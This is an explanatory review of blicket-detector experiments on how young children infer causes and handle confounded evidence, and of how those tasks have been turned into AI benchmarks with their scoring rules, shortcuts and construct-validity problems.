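# Child tests of causal and confounder reasoning as benchmarks for AI

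## Causes, confounders and the toy machine behind the tests

A blicket detector is a toy machine that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain objects on it. Alison Gopnik and David Sobel built the first one for *Detecting blickets* (2000), a set of three studies with 2-, 3- and 4-year-olds. The detector is now a standard tool in developmental psychology for studying how young children work out what causes what. Since 2021, computer scientists have turned blicket detector tasks into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for scoring and comparing AI systems.

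A "blicket" is any object with the hidden power to activate the machine, alone or with others. In a simple trial, an experimenter shows a child the machine and two blocks, A and B, and explains that some blocks are blickets and that blickets make the machine go. She puts both blocks on the machine together, and it lights up. Then she asks the child whether each block is a blicket.

The child cannot yet be sure which blocks are blickets. *Domain-Specific Causal Knowledge and Children's Reasoning about Possibility* (Sobel, 2011) lists four possibilities for two blocks: neither is a blicket, only A is, only B is, or both are. *Theory-Based Causal Inference* (Tenenbaum and Griffiths) points out that at least one must be a blicket, since the machine lit up. That leaves three possibilities, and someone has to try a block by itself to narrow them down.

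*Young children infer causal strength from probabilities and interventions* (Kushnir and Gopnik, 2005) describes the machine as a wooden box with a clear plastic top and a hidden switch. The experimenter works the switch only when an object is on the box, so the object appears to cause the lights and music. This lets her decide in advance what evidence each child will see.

Psychologists invented both the machine and the word "blicket" so that children cannot answer from what they already know. Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues, in *Bayes and blickets*, show how much past knowledge affects causal judgements by comparing a light switch with a headache pill. If a light comes on when you flick a switch, one flick is enough to convince you that the switch did it, because you expect switches to work every time and can think of few other things that would have turned on the light. If a headache goes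 away after you take a pill, you may be less convinced, since headaches also go away for other reasons. A child has no such background for a machine she has never seen, and the word "blicket" gives no hint. In *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues also ruled out appearance as a clue by telling children that blickets do not look different from other objects.

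Children still need some general knowledge to interpret the trials. Sobel points out that a child has to assume that putting a block on the machine sets it off, not the other way round, and that one block's position does not determine another's. The child also has to assume that something stable about a blicket makes the machine go. A child who thinks blickets work only some of the time can reasonably draw a different conclusion from the same trials.

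### Cause, covariation and intervention

Covariation is how often a candidate cause and an effect occur together. One common measure, which Griffiths and colleagues review, is the difference that the candidate makes to the probability of the effect:

ΔP = P(effect | candidate present) − P(effect | candidate absent)

Suppose the machine lights up on all four trials with block A on it and on one of four trials without A. Then ΔP for A is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. In the opening trial, the machine is off when empty and on when it holds both blocks, so ΔP is 1 for both A and B. Covariation therefore gives the child no reason to prefer either block.

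Something can accompany an effect without causing it. In *Mechanisms of theory formation in young children*, Gopnik and Schulz follow philosophers who define X as a cause of Y if changing X from outside, while everything else stays constant, changes Y. Gopnik and Sobel had already included a task in 2000 in which an object accompanied the lights but did not cause them.

An intervention is a change of this kind, and Gopnik and Schulz define it formally with three conditions. Nothing else in the system causes the intervention, it directly fixes the value of X, and it affects other things only through X. A child who puts block A on the machine by itself normally meets all three. Nothing in the machine caused her action, the block is on the machine, and she has done nothing else that could turn on the lights. If she also leans on a switch that works the machine, she breaks the third condition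 and learns little about A.

Kushnir and Gopnik add that people have better grounds for trusting their own interventions than those of others. When you act, you can usually assume that your action caused what follows. You have less reason to assume a causal link when you watch somebody else act, and even less when you only notice that two events tend to go together. This matters for benchmarks because some give a program only a record of trials, while others let it choose the trials.

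### Two rules for the machine

The child also has to work out how blickets combine. Under a disjunctive (OR) rule, any one blicket activates the machine. Under a conjunctive (AND) rule, the machine activates only when all the blickets are on it. Lucas and colleagues compare the first to a burglar alarm, which an intruder or the wind can set off, and the second to a microwave, which runs only if someone has plugged it in and pressed a button.

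If A and B are both blickets, the outcomes are these:

| On the machine | Disjunctive (OR) rule | Conjunctive (AND) rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Off | Off |
| A only | On | Off |
| B only | On | Off |
| A and B | On | On |

The opening trial, with both blocks on the machine, has the same result under either rule. But the rules can lead to different conclusions when someone tries a block alone. Suppose A does nothing by itself. Under the OR rule, A is not a blicket and B must be one, while under the AND rule both are blickets, because the machine needs both to turn on. Someone who assumes the OR rule will therefore misjudge A whenever the machine follows the AND rule.

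*Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (Kosoy, Chan and colleagues, 2022) works through a case with a third object, C, which is not a blicket. (An overhypothesis is a general belief, carried over to new objects, about the kind of rule at work.) Under the OR rule, every combination turns on the machine except C alone. Under the AND rule, the machine turns on only when A and B are both present, with or without C. Objects that are not blickets have no effect, so they do not stop blickets from working.

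Definitions of the AND rule vary slightly. Kosoy and colleagues require at least two blickets on the machine, while GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, require all of them. The definitions agree when there are exactly two blickets but differ with three or more. GX-Chen and colleagues also count the explanations a learner has to consider. N objects and two possible rules give 2^(N+1) combinations of rule and blickets, which is 16 for three objects and 512 for eight.

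### Three meanings of confounding

Even specialists have not settled the vocabulary of confounding. VanderWeele and Shpitser observe in *On the definition of a confounder* (2013) that causal inference researchers have a clear formal definition of confounding but no agreed definition of a confounder. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (2024) describes the meanings of both words as diverse and vague. Research that adapts child tests for AI adds to the difficulty because it draws on psychology, statistics and evaluation design, and it uses at least three meanings.

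In the child tasks, confounding usually means that two candidate causes always occur together, so the evidence doesn't show which one matters. The opening trial is an example of such confounded evidence. So is the two-lever toy of Schulz and Bonawitz, in *Serious fun*, as long as the child and the experimenter always press their levers at the same moment. Both candidates are visible, and trying each one without the other separates them.

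Statisticians more often use "confounder" to mean a common cause of two variables, typically one hidden from whoever is looking at the data. *A Practical Introduction to Regression-based Causal Inference in Meteorology (I)* (2025) uses exercise and health as its example. Age affects both how much people exercise and how healthy they are, so exercise and health could be correlated even if exercise had no effect on health. Here the observer sees only one candidate cause, exercise, and the confounder may be missing from the data. The most direct remedy is a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who exercises. If that isn't possible, researchers can try to measure age and adjust for it.

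Blicket tasks rarely test whether a child or a program can detect a hidden common cause. In the story the child hears, nothing both moves the blocks and lights up the machine. The experimenter actually does both, but the test works only if the child does not suspect this. A good score on a blicket task is therefore weak evidence that a child or a program would think of age in the exercise example.

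Researchers also use "confound" to mean a flaw in an evaluation that offers another explanation of the score. The researcher has to find this kind of confound, because the test-taker has no way to notice it. Kosoy and colleagues faced one when comparing children with reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. The children saw the machine and its objects on a screen. If the programs had received the same pictures, a low score could have come from poor causal reasoning or from trouble recognising the objects, so the researchers gave the programs a symbolic code for each object instead.

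### From a child test to a benchmark

A study with children can use very few problems. In their first experiment, Lucas and colleagues tested 32 children and took each child through the procedure twice. Benchmarks for AI usually need far more problems, partly because a learning program can memorise a short list of answers. Researchers therefore write software that generates problems from a template, changing the objects and the pattern of evidence each time. *ACRE* (Zhang et al., 2021) describes a benchmark of 30,000 problems produced this way.

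AI versions of the test must also replace the blocks, the machine and the child's hands with something a program can process. ACRE uses computer-generated pictures of objects on a lit or unlit machine. GX-Chen and colleagues use a text game for language models, the programs behind chatbots. The game describes a room with a machine and some numbered objects, and the model types commands such as "put object 0 on machine" and reads whether the light is on. After exploring, the model receives the full history of what it did and saw, and answers "True" or "False" when asked whether each object is a blicket.

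Adapting a children's test for AI can change the task. In the on-screen version for children that Kosoy and colleagues started from, a child adds or removes objects and then presses a button to check the machine. Kosoy and colleagues let their reinforcement learners place several objects in one move, after which the software checked the machine and cleared it automatically. They made these changes to simplify the actions, and found that the constant feedback made training more stable. The programs and the children were therefore not doing quite the same task, which matters when comparing their scores.

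The scoring rule can matter as much as the problems. Kosoy and colleagues give a program one point for correctly identifying a blicket and take one away for each wrong label. GX-Chen and colleagues count a trial as correct only if the model is right about every object. Their harder setting has eight objects, two of which are blickets, so a program that answers "False" to all eight questions gets six right without having learned anything about the machine. It would score 75% if the score were the share of correct answers, but it gets zero under the all-or-nothing rule. A program that tosses a coin for each object gets a whole trial right about once in 256 attempts. ACRE reports one score for single questions and another for problems in which a system answers all four questions correctly.

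Answering "False" every time is a shortcut, a way of getting the scored answer without the ability that the researchers want to measure. A less obvious shortcut is to count how often a block and the light go together. If a block has been on the machine alone and the machine lit up each time, a program that only counts will correctly call the block a blicket. Zhang points out that counting is not enough for two other kinds of question. In screening-off questions, the machine lights up with a block only because a real blicket is also there. In backward blocking questions, a block has only ever appeared alongside another that turns out to work alone. A program that only counts could score highly on a benchmark without such questions.

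Psychologists discuss problems like these as questions of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A test of causal reasoning has low construct validity if people or programs can pass it with a shortcut, or if they fail it for reasons unrelated to causal reasoning, such as misreading an instruction or being unable to make out a picture. High and low scores therefore both need checking, but in different ways.

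The central question about these benchmarks is when a score shows causal inference and when a simpler strategy or a flaw in the test explains it. The answer may vary with who or what takes the test, because a shortcut available to one kind of system may not be available to another. A program trained on thousands of ACRE pictures can learn regularities in how the software generates them. A 4-year-old who sees two or three trials at a table has no chance to do that, although she may have simple strategies of her own.

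## How children work out causes from evidence they are shown

The AI benchmarks copy a small group of experiments with children aged about 2 to 6. In most of these experiments, the child watches the trials rather than choosing what to test. Researchers vary the order and outcomes of the trials between tasks, then compare the children's answers to work out how they reasoned.

In *Detecting blickets*, Gopnik and Sobel gave 2- to 4-year-olds two tasks. Both began with a block that set off the machine and that the experimenter called a blicket. In the naming task, the child then saw which other blocks set off the machine and said which were blickets. In the induction task, the experimenter said which other blocks were blickets, and the child predicted which would set off the machine. Young children could learn the link between the blocks and the machine and use it to group the blocks, but neither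 task required them to separate two candidate causes.

### Screening-off

Gopnik, Sobel, Laura Schulz and Clark Glymour took that step in 2001 with 3- and 4-year-olds. In their "one-cause" task, the experimenter put block A on the machine and it lit up. She put block B on alone and nothing happened. Then she put both on together twice, and it lit up both times. The child had to say whether each block was a blicket.

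B was on the machine in two of the three trials in which the machine lit up. But B made no difference when A was there, and it did not light the machine without A. Using this evidence to rule out B as a cause is called screening-off.

A child could also get this right by counting. The machine lit up on all three of A's trials but only two of B's three, so picking the block that lit the machine more often would give A. The researchers therefore added a "two-cause" task with the same counts, in which the experimenter always tested the blocks one at a time.

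| Task | What the child saw | Said A is a blicket | Said B is a blicket |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cause | A: on. B: off. A and B together: on, twice | 96% | 41% |
| Two causes | A: on, three times. B: off once, then on twice | 97% | 81.5% |

Children who only counted would have given the same answers about B in both tasks, but these children called B a blicket about twice as often in the two-cause task. Even in the one-cause task, 41% of the answers about B were "yes", although B had just failed by itself. The researchers attributed this to very young children's habit of saying yes. In a second experiment, they asked 30-month-olds, "Which one is the blicket, A or B?" In the one-cause task, 78% of the answers were A and 22% were B. In the two-cause task, 47% were A and 53% were B.

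A child might also link the word "blicket" with the lights without thinking that the block makes the machine go. A third experiment, with 3- and 4-year-olds, tested this. The experimenter put B on the machine and nothing happened, then replaced it with A, which started the machine. With the machine still running, she put B back next to A and asked, "Can you make it stop?" The children had never seen anyone stop the machine by removing a block. They took off A alone 75% of the time. When B had also started the machine by itself, they most often took off both blocks (50% of the time).

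Children also use screening-off in tasks that don't involve machines. Gopnik and Schulz describe a task in which 4-year-olds watched a toy monkey sneeze at flowers A and B together and at A and C together, but not at B and C together. The children correctly concluded that A alone would make the monkey sneeze. When children saw the flowers one at a time, with the same frequencies of sneezing, they chose among the three at chance.

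### Backward blocking

Sobel, Joshua Tenenbaum and Gopnik (2004) gave 3- and 4-year-olds a harder problem, in which the child never sees one of the blocks tested alone. The children first saw some blocks work and others fail, in roughly equal numbers. Then the experimenter put two new blocks, A and B, on the machine together twice, and it lit up both times. Finally she put A on alone, which lit the machine in some trials but not in others. The children said whether each block was a blicket, and the experimenter asked them to make the machine go.

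| Final trial | Said A is a blicket | Said B is a blicket | Used B alone to make the machine go |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails alone | 6% | 100% | 84% |
| A works alone | 99% | 31% | 19% |

If A alone fails to turn on the machine, B must have turned it on earlier, so B is a blicket. If A works, the earlier trials no longer show whether B is a blicket. Becoming less sure about B at that point is called backward blocking. It is "backward" because the child revises an opinion about B after a trial that did not include B. Younger children revised less, and still called B a blicket half the time after A had worked alone.

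When A works alone, nobody can tell yet whether B is a blicket. Children can't say so when the question is yes-or-no. A sensible child who has to guess might consider how common blickets are.

In an experiment by Sobel, Tenenbaum and Gopnik, as described by Griffiths and colleagues, children saw 12 identical blocks from a box, of which either 2 or 10 activated the machine. The experimenter then drew two new blocks, A and B, from the same box and ran the backward blocking trials. Nearly all the children in both groups called A a blicket. The 4-year-olds tended to say that B was not a blicket when blickets were rare, and that it was one when they were common.

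### Working it through with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule says how much to believe each possible explanation after seeing some evidence:

P(explanation | evidence) = P(evidence | explanation) × P(explanation) / P(evidence)

P(explanation) is the prior, meaning how likely the explanation was beforehand. Griffiths and colleagues apply the rule to the blicket detector. They assume that one block's being a blicket tells you nothing about another's, and that the machine follows the OR rule and never misfires. (Children can learn conjunctive rules as well, but the calculation would then be different.)

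Under these assumptions each explanation either allows a trial's outcome or rules it out. Applying Bayes' rule then comes down to crossing out the explanations that the trial rules out and scaling up the rest until they add to 1. Suppose one block in three is a blicket:

| Which blocks are blickets | Before any trial | After A and B work together | After A works alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4/9 | 0 | 0 |
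| Only A | 2/9 | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| Only B | 2/9 | 2/5 | 0 |
| Both | 1/9 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| **Probability that B is a blicket** | **1/3** | **3/5** | **1/3** |

The probability that B is a blicket is the sum of the "only B" and "both" rows. It rises from about 0.33 to 0.6 when the two blocks activate the machine together, because at least one of them must be a blicket. It falls back to 0.33 when A activates the machine alone, because A explains the earlier result. Repeating the trial with both blocks does not change these probabilities, since the machine never misfires. If A had not activated the machine, "only B" would have been the only explanation left, and the probability for B would have risen to 1.

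If five blocks in six are blickets, the same steps raise the probability that B is a blicket from 0.83 to about 0.86, then return it to 0.83. The fall is small because B was probably a blicket to begin with. In general, with a prior of p, the probability goes from p to 1/(2 − p) and back to p. A researcher who wants to see a clear fall should therefore use a population of blocks in which blickets are fairly rare.

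Griffiths and colleagues tested the whole sequence on 60 college students. They disguised a coffee maker as a detector of "super lead" and gave the students a cup of golf pencils, some of which were supposedly "super pencils". Each student first saw 12 pencils tested, of which between 2 and 10 set off the detector, depending on the group. The students then rated two new pencils on a seven-point scale before either was tested, after the two set off the detector together, and after one set it off alone.

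The Bayesian model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the 30 average ratings. The researchers set the model's prior to the proportion of super pencils that each group had seen and did not tune the model to the ratings. A standard measure of causal strength that ignores the base rate had a correlation of only 0.325 with the ratings.

This is good evidence that adults' judgements rise and fall roughly in line with Bayes' rule, at least with two objects and a clearly explained OR rule. It doesn't show that anyone does the arithmetic, and it provides little evidence about 4-year-olds, who gave much coarser yes-or-no answers, and only at the end.

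### What association can explain

The main rival account is associative learning, in which each block simply builds up a stronger or weaker link with the light. The standard version is the Rescorla-Wagner model of 1972, developed to explain conditioning. After each trial, every block on the machine changes by the same amount:

change in strength = learning rate × (outcome − total strength of the blocks on the machine)

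The outcome is 1 if the machine lights up and 0 if it doesn't. Learning is fast when the outcome is surprising and stops when the blocks present already predict it.

With a learning rate of 0.5 and every block starting at 0, A rises to 0.5 on its own trial in the one-cause task, and B stays at 0 when it fails. The first trial with both blocks adds 0.25 to each, leaving A at 0.75 and B at 0.25. Their total is then 1, so the second trial with both adds nothing. In the two-cause task, A finishes at 0.875 and B at 0.75. Children's answers follow the same pattern, with B scoring well below A in the first task and only slightly below it in the second. The screening-off results therefore rule out simple counting, but they don't distinguish Bayesian from associative learning.

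The model handles backward blocking less well. When A and B set off the machine together, both their values rise to 0.5. A's value then rises to 0.75 if A works alone, or drops to 0.25 if it fails. B's value stays at 0.5 either way, because the formula only changes the values of blocks that are on the machine. A child who learned like this would give the same answer about B in both cases, but the children in the 2004 study said yes 100% of the time when A failed and 31% of the time when it worked.

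In the 1990s, several associative theorists, including Linda Van Hamme and Edward Wasserman, revised the 1972 model so that a block loses strength when the effect happens without it. B's strength then falls when A works alone, which matches the children's answers. Backward blocking by itself therefore counts against the original model but not against the revised versions.

The base-rate experiment better separates the two accounts. In *Don't throw the associative baby out with the Bayesian bathwater*, Benton, Kamper and colleagues argue for an associative view of children, but acknowledge that even the revised model predicts the same answers whether blickets are rare or common. An obvious fix is to give new blocks a higher starting strength when blickets are common. Griffiths and colleagues object that this leaves unexplained how the learner sets that starting strength. They add that a single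 strength value can't distinguish a box in which a tenth of the blocks always work from one in which every block works a tenth of the time.

The 4-year-olds' answers are good evidence that they use base rates, but they don't show that their belief that B works rose and then fell. After A works alone, the Bayesian answer about B is just the base rate, which is also the best guess about a block that nobody has tested. A child who ignored the trials with both blocks and guessed from what she had seen in the box would give the same final answer.

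### Whether belief in B really falls

McCormack, Butterfill and colleagues (2009), in *Cue Competition Effects and Young Children's Causal and Counterfactual Inferences*, pointed out a related problem with the main backward blocking result. The 2004 study compared children's answers about B in two cases, one where A had worked and one where A had failed. A's failure proves that B is a blicket, which increases "yes" answers in the second case. That increase alone could explain the difference between the cases, without any blocking.

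They proposed a different comparison, using control trials in which two blocks set off the machine together and then an unrelated third block worked or failed alone. The third block gives no evidence about the original pair, so children's answers about the pair should not change. If children show blocking, they should say yes to B less often after A works than after the unrelated block works.

The researchers first repeated the original comparison with 19 4-year-olds and 26 children aged 5 to 6. Both age groups called B a blicket about 58% of the time after A worked and every time after A failed, much as in the earlier study. Then they ran the experiment with the new controls on other children. These are the percentages of "yes" answers about B when the pair came first:

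| Final trial | 4-year-olds | 5- to 6-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| A works alone | 92% | 50% |
| Unrelated block works alone | 95% | 76% |
| A fails alone | 97% | 100% |
| Unrelated block fails alone | 87% | 80% |

The older children showed blocking. Their rates of 50% and 76% are not far from the 50% and 67% that Bayes' rule gives if half of all blocks are blickets, as in the training trials. They also showed about as much blocking when the experimenter tested A before the pair as when A came after. The 1972 associative model predicts blocking only when A comes first, so this result counts against it.

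The 4-year-olds showed no reliable difference between the test trials and the controls. McCormack and colleagues found that 30 of the 38 answered as if every block were a blicket unless they had seen it fail. The researchers suggest that 4-year-olds said no to B more often in the original comparison because they thought they had to pick one of the two blocks, so they rejected B once they had picked A. The control trials may have made it clearer that they didn't have to choose between the blocks.

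This is a serious objection to the claim that 4-year-olds show backward blocking, though it doesn't settle how they reason. A Bayesian child who expected nearly every block to be a blicket would also show almost no fall, as the calculation with a prior of 5/6 shows. But these children had seen half of the training blocks fail, and they would have had to ignore that evidence to expect so many blickets. The "yes unless it fails" strategy also can't explain why 4-year-olds in the base-rate experiment tended to reject B when blickets were rare.

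The researchers also asked new groups of children what would have happened if the experimenter had put only B on the machine. Children aged 5 to 6 again showed blocking: 48% said the machine would have gone off, compared with 69% in the control trials. The 4-year-olds again showed no reliable difference. When the researchers asked a vaguer question, about what would have happened without A, even the older group's blocking was not statistically significant.

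McCormack and colleagues do not rule out blocking in 4-year-olds. They cite an earlier experiment by Tom Beckers and colleagues that found modest blocking in both 4- and 8-year-olds, and a later one that found none in 3-year-olds. They think the improvement with age fits a third account, in which blocking on this task depends on effortful, step-by-step reasoning. Adults show less blocking when they do a second task at the same time, which suggests that blocking uses working memory. Griffiths and colleagues cite the 2009 study as support for their own view, since the older children did revise their opinion of B.

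Even a choice that seems to show the easier inference, that B must be a blicket because A failed, can have a simpler explanation. *The development of reasoning by exclusion in infancy* (Feiman, Mody and Carey, 2022) distinguishes ruling out one option from becoming more confident in the other. A toddler who has seen A fail may reach for B only because it is the one left, without concluding that it must work. In hidden-object tasks, children show this extra confidence only from about age 4. When 4- to 6-year-olds found nothing behind the first two of three screens, they hurried to the third, whereas dogs slowed down.

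Feiman and colleagues found that children failed a toddler version of the blicket task at 15 months, succeeded unreliably at 17 months and succeeded consistently by 20 months. But Benton and colleagues cite an eye-movement study in which 8-month-olds seemed to make backward blocking inferences much as preschoolers do, while 5-month-olds seemed to rely more on association. The age at which children appear able to make an inference depends heavily on whether researchers measure eye movements, reaching or spoken answers.

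### More than two objects

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from tasks with two candidate causes. As objects are added, the Bayesian problem gets harder much more quickly than the associative one. With four objects, an associative learner tracks four associative strengths, while a Bayesian learner must consider 16 possible combinations of blickets. Benton and colleagues therefore suspected that children would fall back on association as the number of objects grew.

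Sixty-three children aged 5 and 6 watched an animated machine on a screen. Three coloured circles, A, B and C, came down onto the machine together and set it off. Then A came down alone and either set it off or did not. In the control trials, a fourth circle, D, came down instead. When A set off the machine, the children were less likely to call B and C blickets (things that set off the machine) than the matching circles in the control trials, an effect known as backward blocking. When A failed, they should have become more confident that B and C were blickets, but their answers did not differ reliably from those in the control trials.

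The control trials gave the associative account its best evidence. D had worked by itself, so it was certainly a blicket, while any one of the other three circles might not have been. But the children called each of the four circles a blicket about equally often. Counting would produce this result, since each circle had been on the machine the same number of times when it went off. The "yes unless it fails" strategy, which the researchers did not test as a separate model, would also produce it.

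In a second experiment, 64 other children saw A, B and C work together, and then saw A and B together either work or fail. This time they showed no sign of revising their opinion of C in either case. If half of all objects are blickets, then after all three work together, each has a probability of about 0.57 of being one. If A and B then work, the probability for C drops only to 0.5, a change small enough for a study of this size to miss. If A and B fail, C must be a blicket, so its probability rises to 1. The children's failure to notice this larger change is much harder to reconcile with Bayesian reasoning.

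The result isn't clear evidence for association either. An associative learner would lower its ratings of A and B after seeing them fail together, but the researchers found no reliable effect of which object they asked about. Some children may have lost track of what had happened.

Benton and colleagues also compared the children's answers with two computer models. One used Bayes' rule with several possible priors. The other was a small neural network with a learning rule equivalent to Rescorla-Wagner. The network was closer to the children's answers in 7 of 10 comparisons and the Bayesian model in 2, with one tie. The differences were often small. In the first experiment, the overall error was 0.15 for the network and 0.17 for the Bayesian model. The network was also trained on the events for at least 800 rounds, while each child saw them only a few times. The researchers conclude that children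 use both Bayesian and associative processes, and rely more on association when there is more to keep track of.

The researchers give several reasons for caution. They did not show the children how common blickets were, information that had produced the most distinctively Bayesian answers in earlier work. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, they used a screen instead of real blocks, which may have made the answers noisier. Adults in a similar study with three and four objects answered more as the Bayesian model predicts, so answers may become more Bayesian with age.

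Psychologists therefore still disagree about the human standard that the benchmarks use. This matters for claims that an AI system reasons "like a 4-year-old". A program that called every object a blicket until it saw that object fail would answer much as most of McCormack's 4-year-olds did. It would also get the one-cause task right, identify the flower that made the monkey sneeze, and correctly choose B after A failed. To detect this strategy, a benchmark would need questions that it gets wrong, such as whether B is a blicket when A works alone and blickets are rare.

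## How children respond to confounded evidence

The backward blocking tasks ended with a yes-or-no question, even when nobody could have known the answer. A child who notices that evidence is confounded can look for better evidence, which is more useful than guessing. To find out whether young children do this, researchers gave them a toy and watched them play.

### The two-lever toy

Schulz and Bonawitz tested 64 children with an average age of 4 years 9 months. The toy was a red box with two levers. One lever raised a duck and the other raised a puppet made of drinking straws. Both popped up in the middle of the box, so the children couldn't tell from their position which lever moved which.

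In the confounded condition, the child and the experimenter each pressed one of the red box's two levers at the same moment, three times. The duck and the puppet appeared together every time. One lever might have raised both, each might have raised one, or the toy might have needed both levers. The experimenter then brought out a new yellow box with a single lever, told the child to play, and walked out of sight for 60 seconds. Children usually prefer a new toy to a familiar one, so a child who goes back to the red box has some reason other than novelty.

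Three other groups saw the levers work separately at least once, which showed them what each lever did. Each of the four groups had 16 children.

| Condition | What the child saw | Played longer with | Moved each lever separately during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | Both levers together, three times | Red box | 75% |
| Matched for effects | Both together twice, then one lever each in turn | New box | 31% |
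| Matched for trials | Both together once, then one lever each in turn | New box | 50% |
| No independent play | Both together, then the experimenter pressed each lever alone, then both together again | Neither | 50% |

Each control condition deals with a different alternative explanation. In the first, children saw the duck and the puppet three times each, as in the confounded condition, so they had not seen less of either. But this took an extra turn, which might have bored them, so the second control had exactly three turns. In both of these conditions the child had pressed a lever alone, which might have made them less likely to go back to the red box. In the third, the child never pressed a lever without the experimenter.

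All four groups played for about the same total time but divided it differently between the toys (p < 0.0001 for the interaction between condition and toy). Children in the confounded condition spent more time with the red box than children in any of the three controls. They were no more likely to reach first for the red box than for the new one, while children in the other groups usually reached for the new box first. Confounding therefore removed the usual initial preference for a new toy, and the preference for the red box developed over the minute of play.

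Among the control groups, the researchers did not find that children who had seen the duck and the puppet pop up together twice played more with the red box than those who had seen it once. They should have played more if they simply liked seeing the two pop up together. With 16 children in each group, though, the researchers could have missed a small difference.

Twelve of the 16 children in the confounded condition moved each lever separately at some point, which is enough to work out the toy. This is weaker evidence than the play times, because half the children in two of the control groups did the same, a difference that could easily be chance, and the confounded group also spent longer with the box. The researchers didn't ask afterwards which lever did what, so the experiment doesn't show that the children learned from their play.

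Most of the children were visitors to a science museum, where families may be especially keen on exploring. Schulz's group has reported similar results with other toys. In one experiment in *Weighing the evidence*, Bonawitz, Lim and Schulz showed 54 children aged 6 and 7 a lopsided block balanced on a post, held in place by a hidden magnet. Some children believed that a block balances at its middle, and others that it balances nearer the heavy end. Both groups played longer with the block when it had balanced in the place they thought was wrong. Children aged 4 and 5, who had no firm theory of balance, preferred a new toy to the block, wherever the block had balanced. Because the evidence was surprising rather than confounded, the experiment supports the general idea that children explore what they can't yet explain, but it doesn't replicate the lever experiment.

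### Separating the beads

A child can play longer with a confounded toy without understanding confounding. Cook, Goodman and Schulz (2011), in *Where science starts*, point out that longer play would help even a child who acts at random, since the more different things she tries, the more likely she is to hit on an informative one. A child might be curious about the red box without knowing that she can find out how it works by pressing one lever at a time.

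To separate these possibilities, Cook and colleagues used large plastic beads that snap together and a machine that lit up and played music. The experimenter put four beads on the machine one at a time. For some children all four set it off, and for others only two did. She then brought out two new pairs of beads, one that could be snapped apart and one that was glued together. Each pair set off the machine, and the experimenter left the child to play for a minute.

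If every bead so far has worked, both beads in a new pair probably work too, but if only half have worked, the evidence from the pair is confounded because either bead alone could be responsible. A child can resolve this by pulling apart a separable pair and testing each bead alone. If children understand what they need to find out, uncertainty should lead them to run this test more often, rather than just play more in every way.

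The researchers describe the best choice with expected information gain, which is how much a test should reduce uncertainty on average. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If p is the probability of each explanation, then:

uncertainty = −Σ p × log₂ p

expected information gain = uncertainty now − Σ P(result) × uncertainty after that result

The first sum runs over the explanations and the second over the possible results of the test. Suppose each new bead has an even chance of working. After the pair sets off the machine, three equally likely explanations remain: only the left bead works, only the right bead works, or both do. The uncertainty is therefore log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

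| Test | Result | Probability | Explanations left | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left bead alone | On | 2/3 | Only left, or both | 1 bit |
| Left bead alone | Off | 1/3 | Only right | 0 bits |
| Both beads again | On | 1 | All three | 1.58 bits |

Testing the left bead reduces the child's uncertainty from 1.585 bits to an average of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.667 bits, an expected gain of about 0.92 bits. Putting the pair back on the machine or laying the glued pair flat on it gains nothing, because the child already knows what will happen. If 95% of beads work, testing one bead alone gains only about 0.28 bits, since it will almost certainly work.

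The first experiment had 60 children, who were about four and a half on average. Cook and colleagues counted a child as doing the informative experiment only if she tested both separated beads, one at a time. They split the children who had seen half the beads work into two groups. In one group, only the second bead the child tried would work, and in the other, both would. In a second experiment, 40 other children were given only the glued pair.

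| Beads available | Children who had seen all four beads work | Children who had seen two of four work |
|---|---|---|
| One separable pair and one glued pair | 1 of 20 | 9 of 20 and 10 of 20 |
| Glued pair only | 1 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The children in the second experiment couldn't pull the glued pair apart, so they stood it on end so that only one bead touched the machine, then turned it over and tried the other. The experimenter had never shown them this, and the researchers hadn't thought of it until they saw children do it in a pilot study. The test was sensible given what the children believed, but they were wrong about the mechanism, because anything that pressed on the platform would have set off the machine while a hidden switch was on.

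These results are fairly good evidence against the objection about random play. Cook and colleagues sorted the children's play in the first experiment into seven kinds of action. Children who had seen only some beads work tried about as many kinds as children who had seen every bead work, roughly four each. The only clear difference was in playing with the separated beads on the machine, which 63% of the first group did, compared with 18% of the second.

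Expected information gain does not fully explain these results. For both groups, testing a bead alone is more informative than retesting the pair, even when nearly all beads work. A child who cared only about information would test the two beads one at a time either way, but only 1 in 20 did so after seeing every bead work. Children probably weigh what they might learn against other fun things they could do, which the formula does not include. Even among children with ambiguous evidence, more than half never completed the informative experiment. Cook and colleagues add that the children may not have known beforehand to isolate the beads, and could have worked it out during the session.

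The lever and bead studies compare children who have more to find out with children who have less. *Children's exploratory play tracks the discriminability of hypotheses* (Siegel, Magid and colleagues, 2021) measured exploration on a finer scale. Children aged 4 to 8 shook a closed box to guess which of two numbers of marbles was inside. They shook it longer when the two numbers would sound more alike, such as eight and six rather than eight and two. Across 16 pairs of numbers, average shaking time correlated at 0.95 with a standard measure of how hard the sounds are to tell apart. The number of marbles actually in the box made no difference. Children therefore seem to judge how much evidence they need, although they did not have to choose a test in this game because shaking the box was the only option.

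### Choosing between tests

School-age children often do badly when they have to choose an experiment. One explanation, which Leona Schauble and colleagues proposed in 1991, is that children experiment like engineers rather than scientists, trying to make something happen instead of finding out why it happens. The bead experiment can't show which of these children are trying to do, because a child who tests a bead that works alone also makes the machine light up.

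Lapidow and Walker (2020), in *Informative experimentation in intuitive science*, tested the idea with children aged 4 to 6 and a toy with two interlocking gears. A broken gear doesn't spin and stops its neighbour from spinning. In the first experiment, 48 children saw a pair of gears that failed to spin. The experimenter told them that either both gears were broken or only one particular gear was. The children could then watch one of the two gears on its own. Watching the gear that was broken under both explanations would give 0 bits of information, because it would stay still either way. Watching the other gear would show which explanation was true, a gain of 1 bit if the two were equally likely.

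Children clearly preferred the informative gear and drew conclusions that fitted what they then saw. In a second experiment, they still preferred the informative test, even though it was less likely than the uninformative one to make a gear spin. This is good evidence against the engineering account, at least for a toy with two parts and a choice between two tests.

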